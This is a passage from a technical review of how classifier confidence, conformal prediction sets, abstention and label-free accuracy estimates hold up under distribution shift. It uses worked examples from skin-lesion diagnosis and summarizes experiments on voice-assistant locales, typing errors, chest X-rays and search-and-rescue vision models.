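With 200 cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 181st score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a message to which the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.74 for billing, 0.16 for technical support and 0.10 for sales, the set is "billing or technical support".

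The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 positions in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 181 with probability 181/201, just over 90%. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the set as containing every label for which a statistical test would not reject exchangeability. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any population, but only on average over cases. Even with no shift, guaranteeing the hit rate separately for each input would generally require sets too large to be useful.

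If the second hospital differs from the first, exchangeability fails. Doula proves that without deployment labels or assumptions about structure, a method that guarantees a hit rate of 1 − *α* must, in the worst case, return sets with an average size of at least

$$(1-\alpha)\,K$$

where *K* is the number of possible labels. For ten diseases and a 90% hit rate, that is nine diseases per patient. The proof imagines a domain where labels are uniformly random and unrelated to the inputs. A set of size *m* then contains the correct label with probability *m*/*K*, so a 90% hit rate needs sets that average 90% of the labels.

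In such a domain, even a method with unlimited labels would need sets that large, because nothing predicts the label. A method without deployment labels has to return the same large sets in a well-behaved domain too, if the source data and deployment inputs are the same in both, because it cannot distinguish the two domains. Under unrestricted shift, the guarantee would therefore require sets of nine diseases per patient even if the two hospitals were identical.

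*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for methods that must achieve the hit rate in every class. Suppose some of the second hospital's lesions are pale, and the classifier gives them a low probability of malignancy. The images look the same whether none of these pale lesions are malignant or many are. A rule that guarantees to catch 90% of malignant lesions must therefore often include "malignant" in its prediction set for pale ones, which is unnecessary if they are all benign.

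In their experiments, with a target of 90%, thresholds from one collection of recordings of human actions had a hit rate of only 50% on another collection, and about zero in the worst class. When a classifier of household objects moved from clip art to photographs, the hit rate was 98% overall but 19% in the worst class. Setting a separate source threshold for each class raised the worst-class rate to 86% but roughly doubled the size of the sets. Separate thresholds barely helped on the action recordings.

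Labels from the deployment domain make useful guarantees possible again. To guarantee a 90% hit rate in every class with 95% confidence, the method of Han and colleagues needs at least 74 labels per class for 60 classes, or 42 per class for two. At the 6% malignancy rate used earlier, the second hospital would have to label about 700 lesions to get about 42 malignant ones. With fewer labels per class, the method cannot set an informative threshold, and even with enough, the prediction sets can be large. With 60 classes and 79 labels per class, they were 4.4 times as large as sets from an ordinary conformal method using deployment labels. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

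A developer who learns the correct answer after each prediction can instead use it to adjust later predictions. Adaptive conformal inference enlarges the next prediction set after a miss and shrinks it slightly after a hit. With a 10% target and a typical step size of 0.05, at most 10.3% of the first 1,000 sets will miss, however the domain changes. But Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that no method with bounded sets can guarantee the hit rate at every step under unrestricted shift, because the domain can change just after the method has chosen its set. Under such shift, a method can control only the average over time.

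These results still allow guarantees under narrower assumptions. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) constructs valid prediction sets under label shift and allows for uncertainty in the estimated weights. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a lower bound on the hit rate that depends on the size of the shift. Doula assumes that any worsening of the true scores also shows up in the classifier's confidence, and enlarges the sets when confidence falls. This method needs unlabelled pairs of images of the same object, such as one from an old sensor and one from a new one. In 11 of 328 test settings, the uncorrected sets missed their target by more than a percentage point, and the correction fixed all 11 with sets 1.8 times as large on average. The method would not correct for a shift that makes the classifier wrong without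 lowering its confidence.

### Restoring guarantees by abstaining

If a classifier may abstain, some guarantees survive a change of inputs that would otherwise rule them out. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, named after the source distribution *P* and the deployment distribution *Q*. The learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled deployment cases, and returns a classifier together with a region of inputs on which to use it. With high probability, the result must satisfy

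$$P_{\text{source}}(\text{abstain}) + P_{\text{deployment}}(\text{answer and be wrong}) \le \varepsilon$$

for any two distributions of inputs, even with no overlap. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works roughly like this:

1. Train a classifier on the source cases.
2. Search for a rival classifier of the same type that agrees with it on the source cases but disagrees on many deployment cases.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
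4. Repeat until no such rival remains.

In a simple example, lesions wider than some unknown cut-off are malignant and all others are benign. Every labelled lesion from the first hospital is either under 4 mm and benign or over 7 mm and malignant, so any cut-off between 4 and 7 mm fits the labels. If the second hospital has many 5 mm lesions, Rejectron will find classifiers that fit the labels but classify these lesions differently, and it will abstain on them. This causes no abstentions at the first hospital, which has no such lesions.

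The method works because the true rule is a possible rival. If the classifier were still wrong on many accepted deployment cases, the true rule would agree with it on the source cases and disagree with it on those deployment cases, so the search would have continued.

That argument requires the true rule to be the same in both domains and to belong to a known, limited family of rules. PQ learning therefore assumes there is no conditional shift. Its basic form also requires the input to determine the label. This fails in the example with *a* and *b*, and when two lesions look identical but only one is malignant. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest known guarantee for imperfect rules. If the best rule in the family is wrong on 1% of cases in each domain, and the classifier may abstain on 10% of source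 cases, the guarantee allows errors on about 21% of deployment cases. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

PQ learning also sets no fixed limit on abstention in the deployment domain. The limit is the abstention rate in the source domain plus the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A classifier that abstains on every image at the second hospital can satisfy the definition. Like Basu's guarantees, the PQ guarantee limits errors as a share of all cases, not selective risk. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when the training data leave out some groups of people, because the classifier would abstain mainly on those groups. They recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

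*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of actions, such as driving. The system imitates an expert and stops as soon as one of a small set of alternative policies, all consistent with the training data, would act differently.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole domain

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject the deployment domain as a whole. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate there. The learner must also accept, with high probability, when the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, since otherwise it could meet the first condition by always rejecting.

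One of their algorithms compares averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the inputs in the two domains. If any differ too much, it rejects; otherwise it fits a classifier to the source data. Matching these statistics is enough because the algorithm applies only to simple families of rules, for which the statistics limit how much the error can change. The algorithm also needs the source inputs to follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Photographs of skin lesions don't, and nobody knows of a simple family that contains the true rule for diagnosing them.

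Dropping the assumption about source inputs makes the problem much harder. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that rejecting whole domains is then computationally equivalent to PQ learning. Even for rules that separate two classes with a straight line or plane, an efficient algorithm would solve a long-standing problem that researchers widely believe is intractable. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for learners that can request labels for source inputs of their choice.

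A classifier can fail even if the deployment inputs pass every test. When no rule is perfect in both domains, the guaranteed error rate includes a term proportional to *λ*, the lowest sum of source and deployment error that any single rule in the family achieves. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. Suppose the second hospital's images look exactly like the first's, but the correct labels differ for 10% of them. No rule can be right about those images at both hospitals, so *λ* is at least 10%. The algorithm's definition would still require it to accept the domain, and *λ* could not be determined from the unlabelled images.

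## Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer can estimate the classifier's accuracy at the second hospital from unlabelled images by making an assumption about that hospital. Most methods start from the classifier's confidence scores, but they differ in the assumed relationship between those scores and right and wrong answers in the new domain.

### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the mean confidence of the deployment cases, which earlier gave the developer 92% for the second hospital. It is right if the classifier is calibrated in the deployment domain:

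$$P_T(\hat{Y} = Y) = E_T\bigl[P_T(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C)\bigr] = E_T[C]$$

The estimate can still be accurate when the classifier is somewhat miscalibrated, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Its error never exceeds the classifier's true ECE in the deployment domain, but measuring that ECE requires deployment labels.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derive confidence intervals for this estimate. They treat each answer as a coin toss that comes up right with probability *c*, so the variance of the number of right answers is the sum of *c*(1 − *c*). For 1,000 images split evenly between confidence 0.98 and 0.86, the 95% interval runs from about 90.4% to 93.6%. With 100,000 images, it extends less than 0.2 points either side of 92%, even if the true accuracy is 80%, because it accounts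 for chance variation in individual answers but not for miscalibration.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested average confidence on synthetic data, where they could ensure that only the mix of inputs changed. It beat more complicated estimators in many cases, although the ranking of the methods varied greatly between them. Its error often rose linearly with the calibration error.

A common correction, difference of confidences, starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence. In the example, source accuracy is 94% and mean confidence drops from 0.932 to 0.92, so the estimate is 92.8%. The estimate is correct even if the classifier is miscalibrated, as long as the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy is the same in both domains.

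### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues, who proved that every such method depends on assumptions, also proposed one of the best-known methods, average thresholded confidence (ATC). It works as follows:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled source cases.
2. Find the threshold below which the same share of source scores falls.
3. Use the share of deployment scores below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

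In the example with 200 cases, the source error rate is 6%, so the threshold lies just above the 12 lowest scores. If 15% of scores at the second hospital fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

The 12 cases below the threshold are mostly not the 12 errors. In the version of the example with three bins, the classifier made only 4 errors among its 40 lowest-scoring answers. At least 8 of the 12 cases below the threshold are therefore right, and an equal number of errors lie above it. In general, the estimate is correct exactly when these two groups are the same size in the deployment domain:

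$$P_T(\text{right},\ C < t) = P_T(\text{wrong},\ C \ge t)$$

The choice of threshold makes this true in the source domain, but nothing makes it true at the second hospital.

Suppose the second hospital has 1,000 images, 150 of them below the threshold, and the estimate of 85% happens to be correct. Its pathologists then adopt a broader definition of malignancy, which reclassifies as malignant 100 lesions that the classifier had correctly called benign with confidence above the threshold. In this conditional shift, the images and scores stay the same, so ATC still gives 85%, but accuracy falls to 75%. The estimates from average confidence and difference of confidences would not change either.

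ATC can also fail under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple problem in which one feature determines the label and a second, misleading feature usually agrees with it. They prove that ATC is accurate for a classifier that relies on both features if the only change is how often the misleading feature agrees with the label. But if the reliable feature has a narrower range in deployment, the estimate can be too high, even though each input still has the same label. ATC counts low-confidence correct answers as errors, which offsets the confident errors it misses, and the narrower range can remove those correct answers.

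In their original tests, from 2022, Garg and colleagues trained networks on source data and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy on other test sets. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of these tests, after temperature scaling on source data:

| Deployment data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
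| Satellite photographs | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living things, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Objects, unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

A variant of ATC that uses the spread of the probabilities instead of the highest probability cut the errors in the last two rows to 11.4 and 18.3 points.

These tests changed how the images looked or which subtypes they showed, but not what the labels meant, so they largely excluded conditional shifts like the new definition of malignancy. If the second hospital only has a slightly different camera, the first rows may be a fair guide. If its patients have kinds of lesion that were missing from the training data, the last two rows are more relevant, and an estimate that is typically off by 14 or 20 points is little help in deciding whether accuracy is above 90%.

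### Estimating each kind of error

A hospital needs to know how many cancers the classifier misses as well as its overall accuracy. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends average confidence to this question. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas for two labels. If *pᵢ* is the probability that case *i* is positive, and the classifier answers "positive" at or above a threshold *t*, the estimated counts are

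$$\widehat{TP} = \sum_{p_i \ge t} p_i \qquad \widehat{FP} = \sum_{p_i \ge t} (1 - p_i) \qquad \widehat{FN} = \sum_{p_i < t} p_i \qquad \widehat{TN} = \sum_{p_i < t} (1 - p_i)$$

CBPE estimates the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Suppose the classifier gives 100 lesions a malignancy probability of 0.80 and another 900 a probability of 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, CBPE estimates 80 true positives, 20 false positives, 18 false negatives and 882 true negatives. The estimated accuracy is 96.2%, and the estimated recall, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier catches, is 80/98, or 82%.

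Recall is much more sensitive to miscalibration than accuracy is. If 4% of the 900 lesions are malignant instead of 2%, accuracy falls by less than two points, to 94.4%, but recall falls to 69%.

Calibration usually gets worse under covariate shift, so Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, first recalibrate the scores for the new domain. Their method, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), combines CBPE with importance weighting:

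1. Weight each source case, using a second classifier as described earlier. If that classifier gives an input the probability *h*(*x*) of coming from deployment, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T} \cdot \frac{h(x)}{1 - h(x)}$$

2. Recalibrate the original classifier on the labelled source cases, counting each case according to its weight.
3. Apply CBPE to the recalibrated scores of the deployment cases.

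Here *n*ₛ and *n*ₜ are the numbers of source and deployment inputs. Half of the 80 lower-confidence photographs come from phones (77.5% right) and half from dermatoscopes (97.5% right). If 80% of the second hospital's images with confidence 0.86 come from phones, each phone photograph in this group of 80 gets a weight of 1.6 and each dermatoscope photograph 0.4. The weighted accuracy is then 81.5%, so PAPE would replace 0.86 with about 0.815. Without this correction, the estimate for the second hospital's images would be 4.5 points too high.

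Białek and colleagues compared PAPE with other methods on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models, using US census data. PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, AUROC and the F1 score. The researchers warn that it may fail under conditional shift, or if some deployment inputs have no counterpart in the source domain. Census records probably suit PAPE well, because they have a limited set of fields and most combinations of values in one population also occur in another. Photographs from a new kind of camera may have no close counterparts in the source data, so a hospital can infer little from the census results about how well PAPE would work on them.

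### Calibration under label shift

PAPE's weights are the wrong ones if the mix of diseases has changed instead. In *LaSCal* (2024), Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues estimate calibration error under label shift without deployment labels. They first estimate the importance weight *w*ₖ of each label. The probability that label *k* is correct, when the classifier gives it a score of *s*, is then

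$$P_T(Y = k \mid p_k = s) = \frac{w_k\, P_S(p_k = s,\ Y = k)}{P_T(p_k = s)}$$

The numerator requires only source labels and the weights, and the denominator requires only deployment scores. In the earlier example, the formula reproduces the label-shift figures of 93.8% for class 0 on input *a*, where the classifier's score is 0.75, and 58.3% for class 1 on input *b*, where the score is 0.875.

LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimizes the estimated calibration error. A single temperature cannot fully correct both scores in the example, because one has to rise and the other has to fall. A developer who only wants to estimate accuracy could skip this step and average the two corrected figures, which gives the 86.7% found earlier.

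Popordanoska and colleagues created label shift by removing cases until the deployment classes were equally common, so the central assumption held by construction. The table shows the calibration error summed over all labels, multiplied by 100 and averaged over several models:

| Dataset | Temperature scaling on source data | LaSCal | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 labels | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
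| Photographs, 100 labels | 28.5 | 5.9 | 25.1 |
| Product reviews | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Wildlife photographs | 17.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

LaSCal's large lead on the 100-class dataset may be misleading. Its temperatures there were much higher than those of other methods, which Popordanoska and colleagues suspect is due to the optimization. A very high temperature moves every probability towards 1/100. When all 100 classes are equally common, such scores have almost no class-wise calibration error, even though they don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

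The method also needs a lot of data. In tests on images of breast cancer tissue, the estimates were least accurate and tended to be too high with 1,000 source and 1,000 deployment cases. Popordanoska and colleagues give 4,000 cases as an example of enough data, far more than the developer's 200.

### When covariate shift leaves calibration intact

Covariate shift does not always damage calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition under which it does not. Let *η*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier's answer to input *x* is right, as before. Under covariate shift, accuracy at confidence *c* is the same in both domains if and only if

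$$E_S[\eta(X) \mid C = c] = E_T[\eta(X) \mid C = c]$$

The proof is short because each side is the classifier's accuracy at that confidence. The condition is useful because it is much weaker than requiring the inputs to have the same distribution. If the second hospital sends more difficult images, but images with confidence 0.86 are still half phone and half dermatoscope, accuracy at that score is the same at both hospitals. If all the images with that score come from phones, the condition fails, and accuracy at 0.86 drops to 77.5%, as calculated earlier.

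Checking the condition requires *η*, which nobody knows. Dong and colleagues use source labels to train an additional part of the network to estimate each input's label probabilities. They group source and deployment cases by confidence, compare the average estimates in each group, and penalize the network for differences during training. The method therefore depends on these estimates staying accurate on deployment inputs, which is doubtful for the unfamiliar inputs where it is most needed.

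They tested the method on three collections of digits, training on two and deploying on the third. The tests were designed to keep the meaning of the inputs the same, since a 7 has the same label whether it is handwritten or on a house number. For a small network deployed on photographs of house numbers, the method cut ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%. The best competing method reached 23.7%, and calibration with deployment labels reached 1.0%. Despite the large improvement, average confidence could still differ from accuracy by more than 20 points.

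### Testing for a drop in accuracy

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. The suitability filter, which Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Suitability Filter*, turns this into a statistical test:

1. On labelled source cases, fit a model that predicts whether each answer is right from 12 signals, such as the top confidence and the gap between the two highest raw scores.
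2. Apply it to a separate source test set and to the unlabelled deployment cases.
3. Test the hypothesis that the mean predicted correctness is lower in deployment by more than the margin.
4. Return "suitable" if the test rejects that hypothesis at the 5% level, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

The filter never returns "unsuitable". An inconclusive result may mean that accuracy has dropped too far or that there are too few cases to tell. In the example, which uses confidence as the predicted correctness, the mean falls 1.2 points, from 0.932 to 0.92. With 1,000 deployment images and a margin of two points, the result is "suitable". With 50 images and the same margin, it is inconclusive. With a margin of one point, it would almost certainly be inconclusive for any number of images.

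The 5% limit on false approvals holds only if the developer knows how far the predictions are from the true accuracy in each domain and corrects the margin:

$$m' = m + \delta_S - \delta_T$$

Here *δ* is mean predicted correctness minus true accuracy. If the model overstates accuracy by 5 points in the source domain and 12 in deployment, a margin of 10 points has to shrink to 3. Estimating the deployment error requires deployment labels, so Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time. They say the filter has no guarantee without some knowledge of these errors.

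In their main experiments, Pouget and colleagues left the margin uncorrected and set it to zero, so any drop in accuracy made the data unsuitable. On satellite photographs, the filter never approved data on which accuracy was more than 3 points lower than in the source test set. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher, it approved the data over 80% of the time. These results come from nearly 29,000 experiments that reuse 46 groups of photographs and three trained networks. They are good evidence that the predictions carried over within this collection, but weaker evidence about other collections. Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and say it does not address label shift.

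### Comparisons across kinds of shift

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods on chest X-rays. They trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three public collections, then estimated performance on held-out images from the same collection and on the other two. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points within a collection and 5 points on the other collections for the same task.

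Accuracy was one of the easier metrics to estimate. CBPE did considerably worse on recall and failed badly on precision, the share of positive answers that are right. Flühmann and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration. Versions of ATC and difference of confidences that treat positive and negative answers separately did better, and this version of ATC did best overall.

Real image collections differ in many ways at once, so Flühmann and colleagues also created shifts of known kinds. In one experiment, they added white bars to the training images so that the bars usually appeared alongside fluid around the lungs, then varied the strength of this link in the test images. As the link weakened, the estimates fell along with the true performance but remained too high. They call this a covariate shift, which is strictly true only if the rest of the image determines the diagnosis. Otherwise,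 changing the link also changes the probability of disease given the whole image.

In the other experiment, they created label shift by varying the share of patients with the condition from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% in the original data. Every method's estimates were close to the truth at the original share and became less accurate as the share moved away from it. A hospital where the condition is much more or less common than in the sample should therefore not rely on these estimates, however well they worked between the three collections.

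Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, explains why better estimators alone will not remove the difficulty. Moreo proves that, for two labels, a perfect method for calibrating a classifier on unlabelled data, estimating how common each label is, or predicting accuracy would also solve the other two tasks. For example, someone who could predict accuracy on any set of deployment cases could do so for just the answers with confidence 0.86, and the result would be the confidence score those answers should have had.

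Moreo then compared methods from all three fields. To simulate covariate shift, Moreo mixed reviews from one website with increasing numbers from another. The reviews were of films and businesses, and each collection had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. To simulate label shift, Moreo resampled ten datasets so that the share of positive cases varied at random. Each test sample had 250 cases.

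For estimating how common each label is, the order of the methods nearly reversed between covariate shift and label shift. TransCal, a calibration method designed for covariate shift, was the best method under that shift but had the worst average rank of the 13 methods under label shift. KDEy, designed for label shift, had the best average rank under that shift, but under covariate shift it usually did worse than counting the classifier's answers. Difference of confidences was an exception, ranking fairly well under both. For calibration under covariate shift, none of the four specialized calibration methods, including LaSCal and TransCal, had a better average rank than ordinary calibration on source data.

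Moreo knew which shift each experiment contained, but a developer choosing a method for a new hospital usually doesn't know which shift to expect, and several changes may occur together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on these estimators has mostly made strong assumptions about the source of the change. It studies cases where the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time. The second hospital could be such a case if it had both older patients and a faulty camera.

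## Tests of confidence thresholds in changed conditions

Estimating accuracy without labels requires an assumption about how the new population differs from the old one. Researchers who have labels from both populations can instead set a threshold or temperature on the first, apply it unchanged to the second, and count the errors. In the skin-lesion example, they would set the 0.95 threshold at the first hospital and then ask dermatologists to label the images accepted at the second.

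### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In an early study of abstention under shift, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained the language model BERT to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. They tested it on equal numbers of familiar questions, from the dataset it had trained on, and unfamiliar ones, from one of five other datasets. The model got about 80% of the familiar questions right, but only 18% to 48% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on the dataset.

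BERT's confidence was lower on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match its lower accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. In an even mixture of both kinds, these calibration errors would nearly cancel, like those on phone and dermatoscope photographs.

BERT could answer 48% of the mixed questions at 80% accuracy by abstaining when its confidence was low. A confidence score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have allowed 75%. Kamath and colleagues then trained a small second model to predict whether BERT's answer was right, using BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. This raised coverage to 54% when the second model was trained only on familiar questions, and to 56% when half its training cases came from an unfamiliar dataset other than the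 one in the test.

The second model had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source, so the main difficulty was comparing confidence between sources. The coverage figures also depend on a threshold chosen with the test questions' labels. They measure how well the scores rank answers in the mixture, but not whether a threshold set on familiar questions would have kept its accuracy.

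### A threshold calibrated in English

Brom and Weigang tested thresholds carried over from one language to others. Their dataset has the same voice-assistant requests in 52 locales (a locale is a language as used in one country). They set thresholds for Jev on English requests, with a target of 95% accuracy among accepted answers, and applied them to 1,000 different requests in each of the other 51 locales. They repeated this with 2,000 calibration samples and counted the guarantee as kept if at most 5% of the thresholds missed the target.

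The guarantee held in 8 of the 51 locales. In the other 43, between 31% and 100% of the thresholds missed the target. Learn then Test, whose guarantee had held in every test on matching data, did no better than choosing the threshold by sample accuracy.

Yet Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, compared with 0.016 in English. A small example shows how calibration can carry over when a guarantee does not. Suppose a classifier gives every answer a confidence of either 0.99 or 0.93, and is perfectly calibrated in two languages:

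| Language | Answers at 0.99 | Answers at 0.93 | Accuracy above 0.90 | Accuracy above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 96.0% | 99% |
| Second | 20% | 80% | 94.2% | 99% |

A threshold of 0.90 accepts every answer in both languages. It meets a 95% target in the first language and misses it in the second, because more of the second language's requests are difficult.

Jev's case was similar. Its thresholds accepted more than 99% of English requests, and 96.2% of those answers were right, so accuracy could fall by only 1.2 points before the guarantee failed. In the other locales, accuracy was 0.3 to 9.4 points lower than in English, with the largest drops in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh. The guarantee held in every locale with a drop of 1.1 points or less and failed in the rest. The count of eight is uncertain because an accuracy near 95% measured on 1,000 requests has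 a standard error of about 0.7 points.

If the scores were calibrated in every language, a developer could set the threshold at the target itself, such as the 0.95 in the table. Every accepted answer would then have at least a 95% chance of being right, whatever the mix of easy and difficult requests. But the scores must be well calibrated near the threshold, and the error there could be several points even with an ECE of 0.03. Calibration may also fail to carry over to a new task, as Jev's benchmark results showed.

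Labels from each language are a safer basis. Brom and Weigang tried this with two versions of Laya, using 1,000 labelled requests per locale and Learn then Test:

| Version of Laya | Guarantee kept, English labels | Guarantee kept, local labels | Typical answers per 1,000, local labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1 of 51 | 35 of 51 | 45 |
| With further training in Portuguese | 6 of 51 | 20 of 51 | 752 |

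The released version met more of its guarantees mainly by sending nearly all requests to review. Some of the remaining failures are probably due to chance, because each locale had only one fixed set of 1,000 test requests, which could be slightly harder than its calibration set.

### Typing errors

Even within one language, real messages differ from clean test data. Brom and Weigang set thresholds on clean requests, again with a target of 95%. They then altered the test requests by adding typing errors to 10% of the words, removing accents and punctuation, and swapping some neighbouring words.

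| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with errors | Thresholds missing the target, clean | Thresholds missing the target, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya with further training | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya with further training | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

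These thresholds came from a Bayesian bound, but thresholds from Learn then Test also failed under these conditions. Jev was more accurate on the altered English requests than on the altered Portuguese ones, yet its English thresholds failed five times as often. The likely reason is that clean English was easier, so the thresholds accepted about 99% of English requests, compared with 97% of Portuguese ones. A method that maximizes coverage gives up any spare accuracy on the calibration data to accept more requests, which leaves little margin for harder cases.

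A threshold can also fail when overall accuracy barely changes. On news headlines, typing errors lowered Jev's accuracy by half a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance, but half of the thresholds with a 90% target failed.

Those errors were random, but in a separate test Brom and Weigang searched for the most damaging typing error in each of 200 Portuguese requests. A single error per request changed 27.5% of the decisions made by the Laya version with further training and 69% of those made by the released version. In an English example, misspelling "temperature" as "temprature" caused a weather query to be classified as a request for music. They did not run this search on Jev.

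Adding errors to half of Laya's training requests raised its accuracy on altered Portuguese text from 93.0% to 94.6% without reducing its accuracy on clean text. The developer still needs calibration requests with as many errors as real requests.

Clean test data can hide other weaknesses too. Brom and Weigang trained Laya to detect fake news in Portuguese, and it was right on 98% of texts from the same collection as its training data. Removing the punctuation cut its accuracy by 34 points, because Laya had learned to rely on clues such as exclamation marks and quotation marks, which were more common in the collection's fake texts.

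### Label shift and conditional shift

A new language or a typing error can change several things at once. To separate the effects, Priye and colleagues introduced known kinds of shift into a dataset of requests to an automated assistant, including some requests that fit none of the categories. They certified thresholds with a target of 90%, using five trained models and 30 repetitions of each.

The label-shift test raised the share of requests that fit no category from about 6% in the original data to 30%. The conditional-shift test turned a chosen share of the confident right answers into errors without changing the requests.

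| Change | Response | Accuracy of accepted answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Keep the old thresholds | 75.3% | – |
| Label shift | Reweight with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Label shift | Reweight with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional shift of 5% | Recalibrate on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional shift of 10% | Recalibrate on new labels | No certificate | 0% |

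Reweighting corrected for the label shift only when the researchers knew the true class proportions, and even then the classifier answered fewer than half of the requests. A developer would have to estimate those proportions, and reweighting with the estimates missed the target.

Reweighting by inputs cannot repair the conditional shift, but new labels helped when the shift was 5%. At 10%, no repetition produced a certificate. This is the right outcome because if a tenth of the confident right answers become wrong, accuracy among confident answers cannot exceed 90%. Priye and colleagues chose the size of these shifts, so the results show how each repair works but not how often real shifts are this severe.

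### Corrupted images and another hospital

Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on photographs with artificial corruptions, and on tumour images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The classifiers fell further short of an ideal ranking in both tests, and the gap grew as the corruptions became more severe. They conclude that abstention no longer separates the easy cases from the rest in such conditions.

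The wider gap alone does not show that the confidence ranking got worse, because the gap tends to grow whenever accuracy falls. Abstaining at random, for example, leaves a gap of 6 points at 94% accuracy and 30 points at 70%. A hospital that has to answer a fixed share of cases will make more errors whatever the cause, but a better confidence score would help only if the ranking is at fault.

Huang and colleagues had better results with their procedure for accepting machine-generated labels. They calibrated it on ordinary photographs, then applied it to artificially brightened ones. As the brightening increased, the procedure accepted a smaller share of the correct labels, but the error rate among accepted labels changed little.

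One likely reason is that the procedure does not use a fixed threshold. It works roughly as follows:

1. Use the errors in the calibration sample to estimate how many wrong labels would pass each possible threshold.
2. Count how many labels in the new batch actually pass it.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated errors are a small enough share of the labels that pass.

If the classifier is less confident on the new images, fewer labels pass and the procedure becomes stricter without needing newly labelled images. But if a shift produced wrong answers with high confidence, the procedure would count them as passing labels and become more lenient. Huang and colleagues claim no guarantee under shift, and brightness was the only corruption in this test.

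### Recalibration from simulation to reality

Temperature scaling can also fail when it is fitted in one domain and applied in another. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026), Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested two vision models for search-and-rescue robots, one that classifies patches of terrain and a segmentation model that labels individual pixels. They fitted corrections on simulated images of a disaster arena and applied them to 72 photographs of the real arena. Besides temperature scaling, they tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy.

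| Model | Correction | ECE, simulated images | ECE, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier | None | 0.385 | 0.403 |
| Terrain classifier | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Terrain classifier | Isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| Segmentation model | None | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Segmentation model | Temperature scaling | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| Segmentation model | Isotonic regression | 0.301 | 0.248 |

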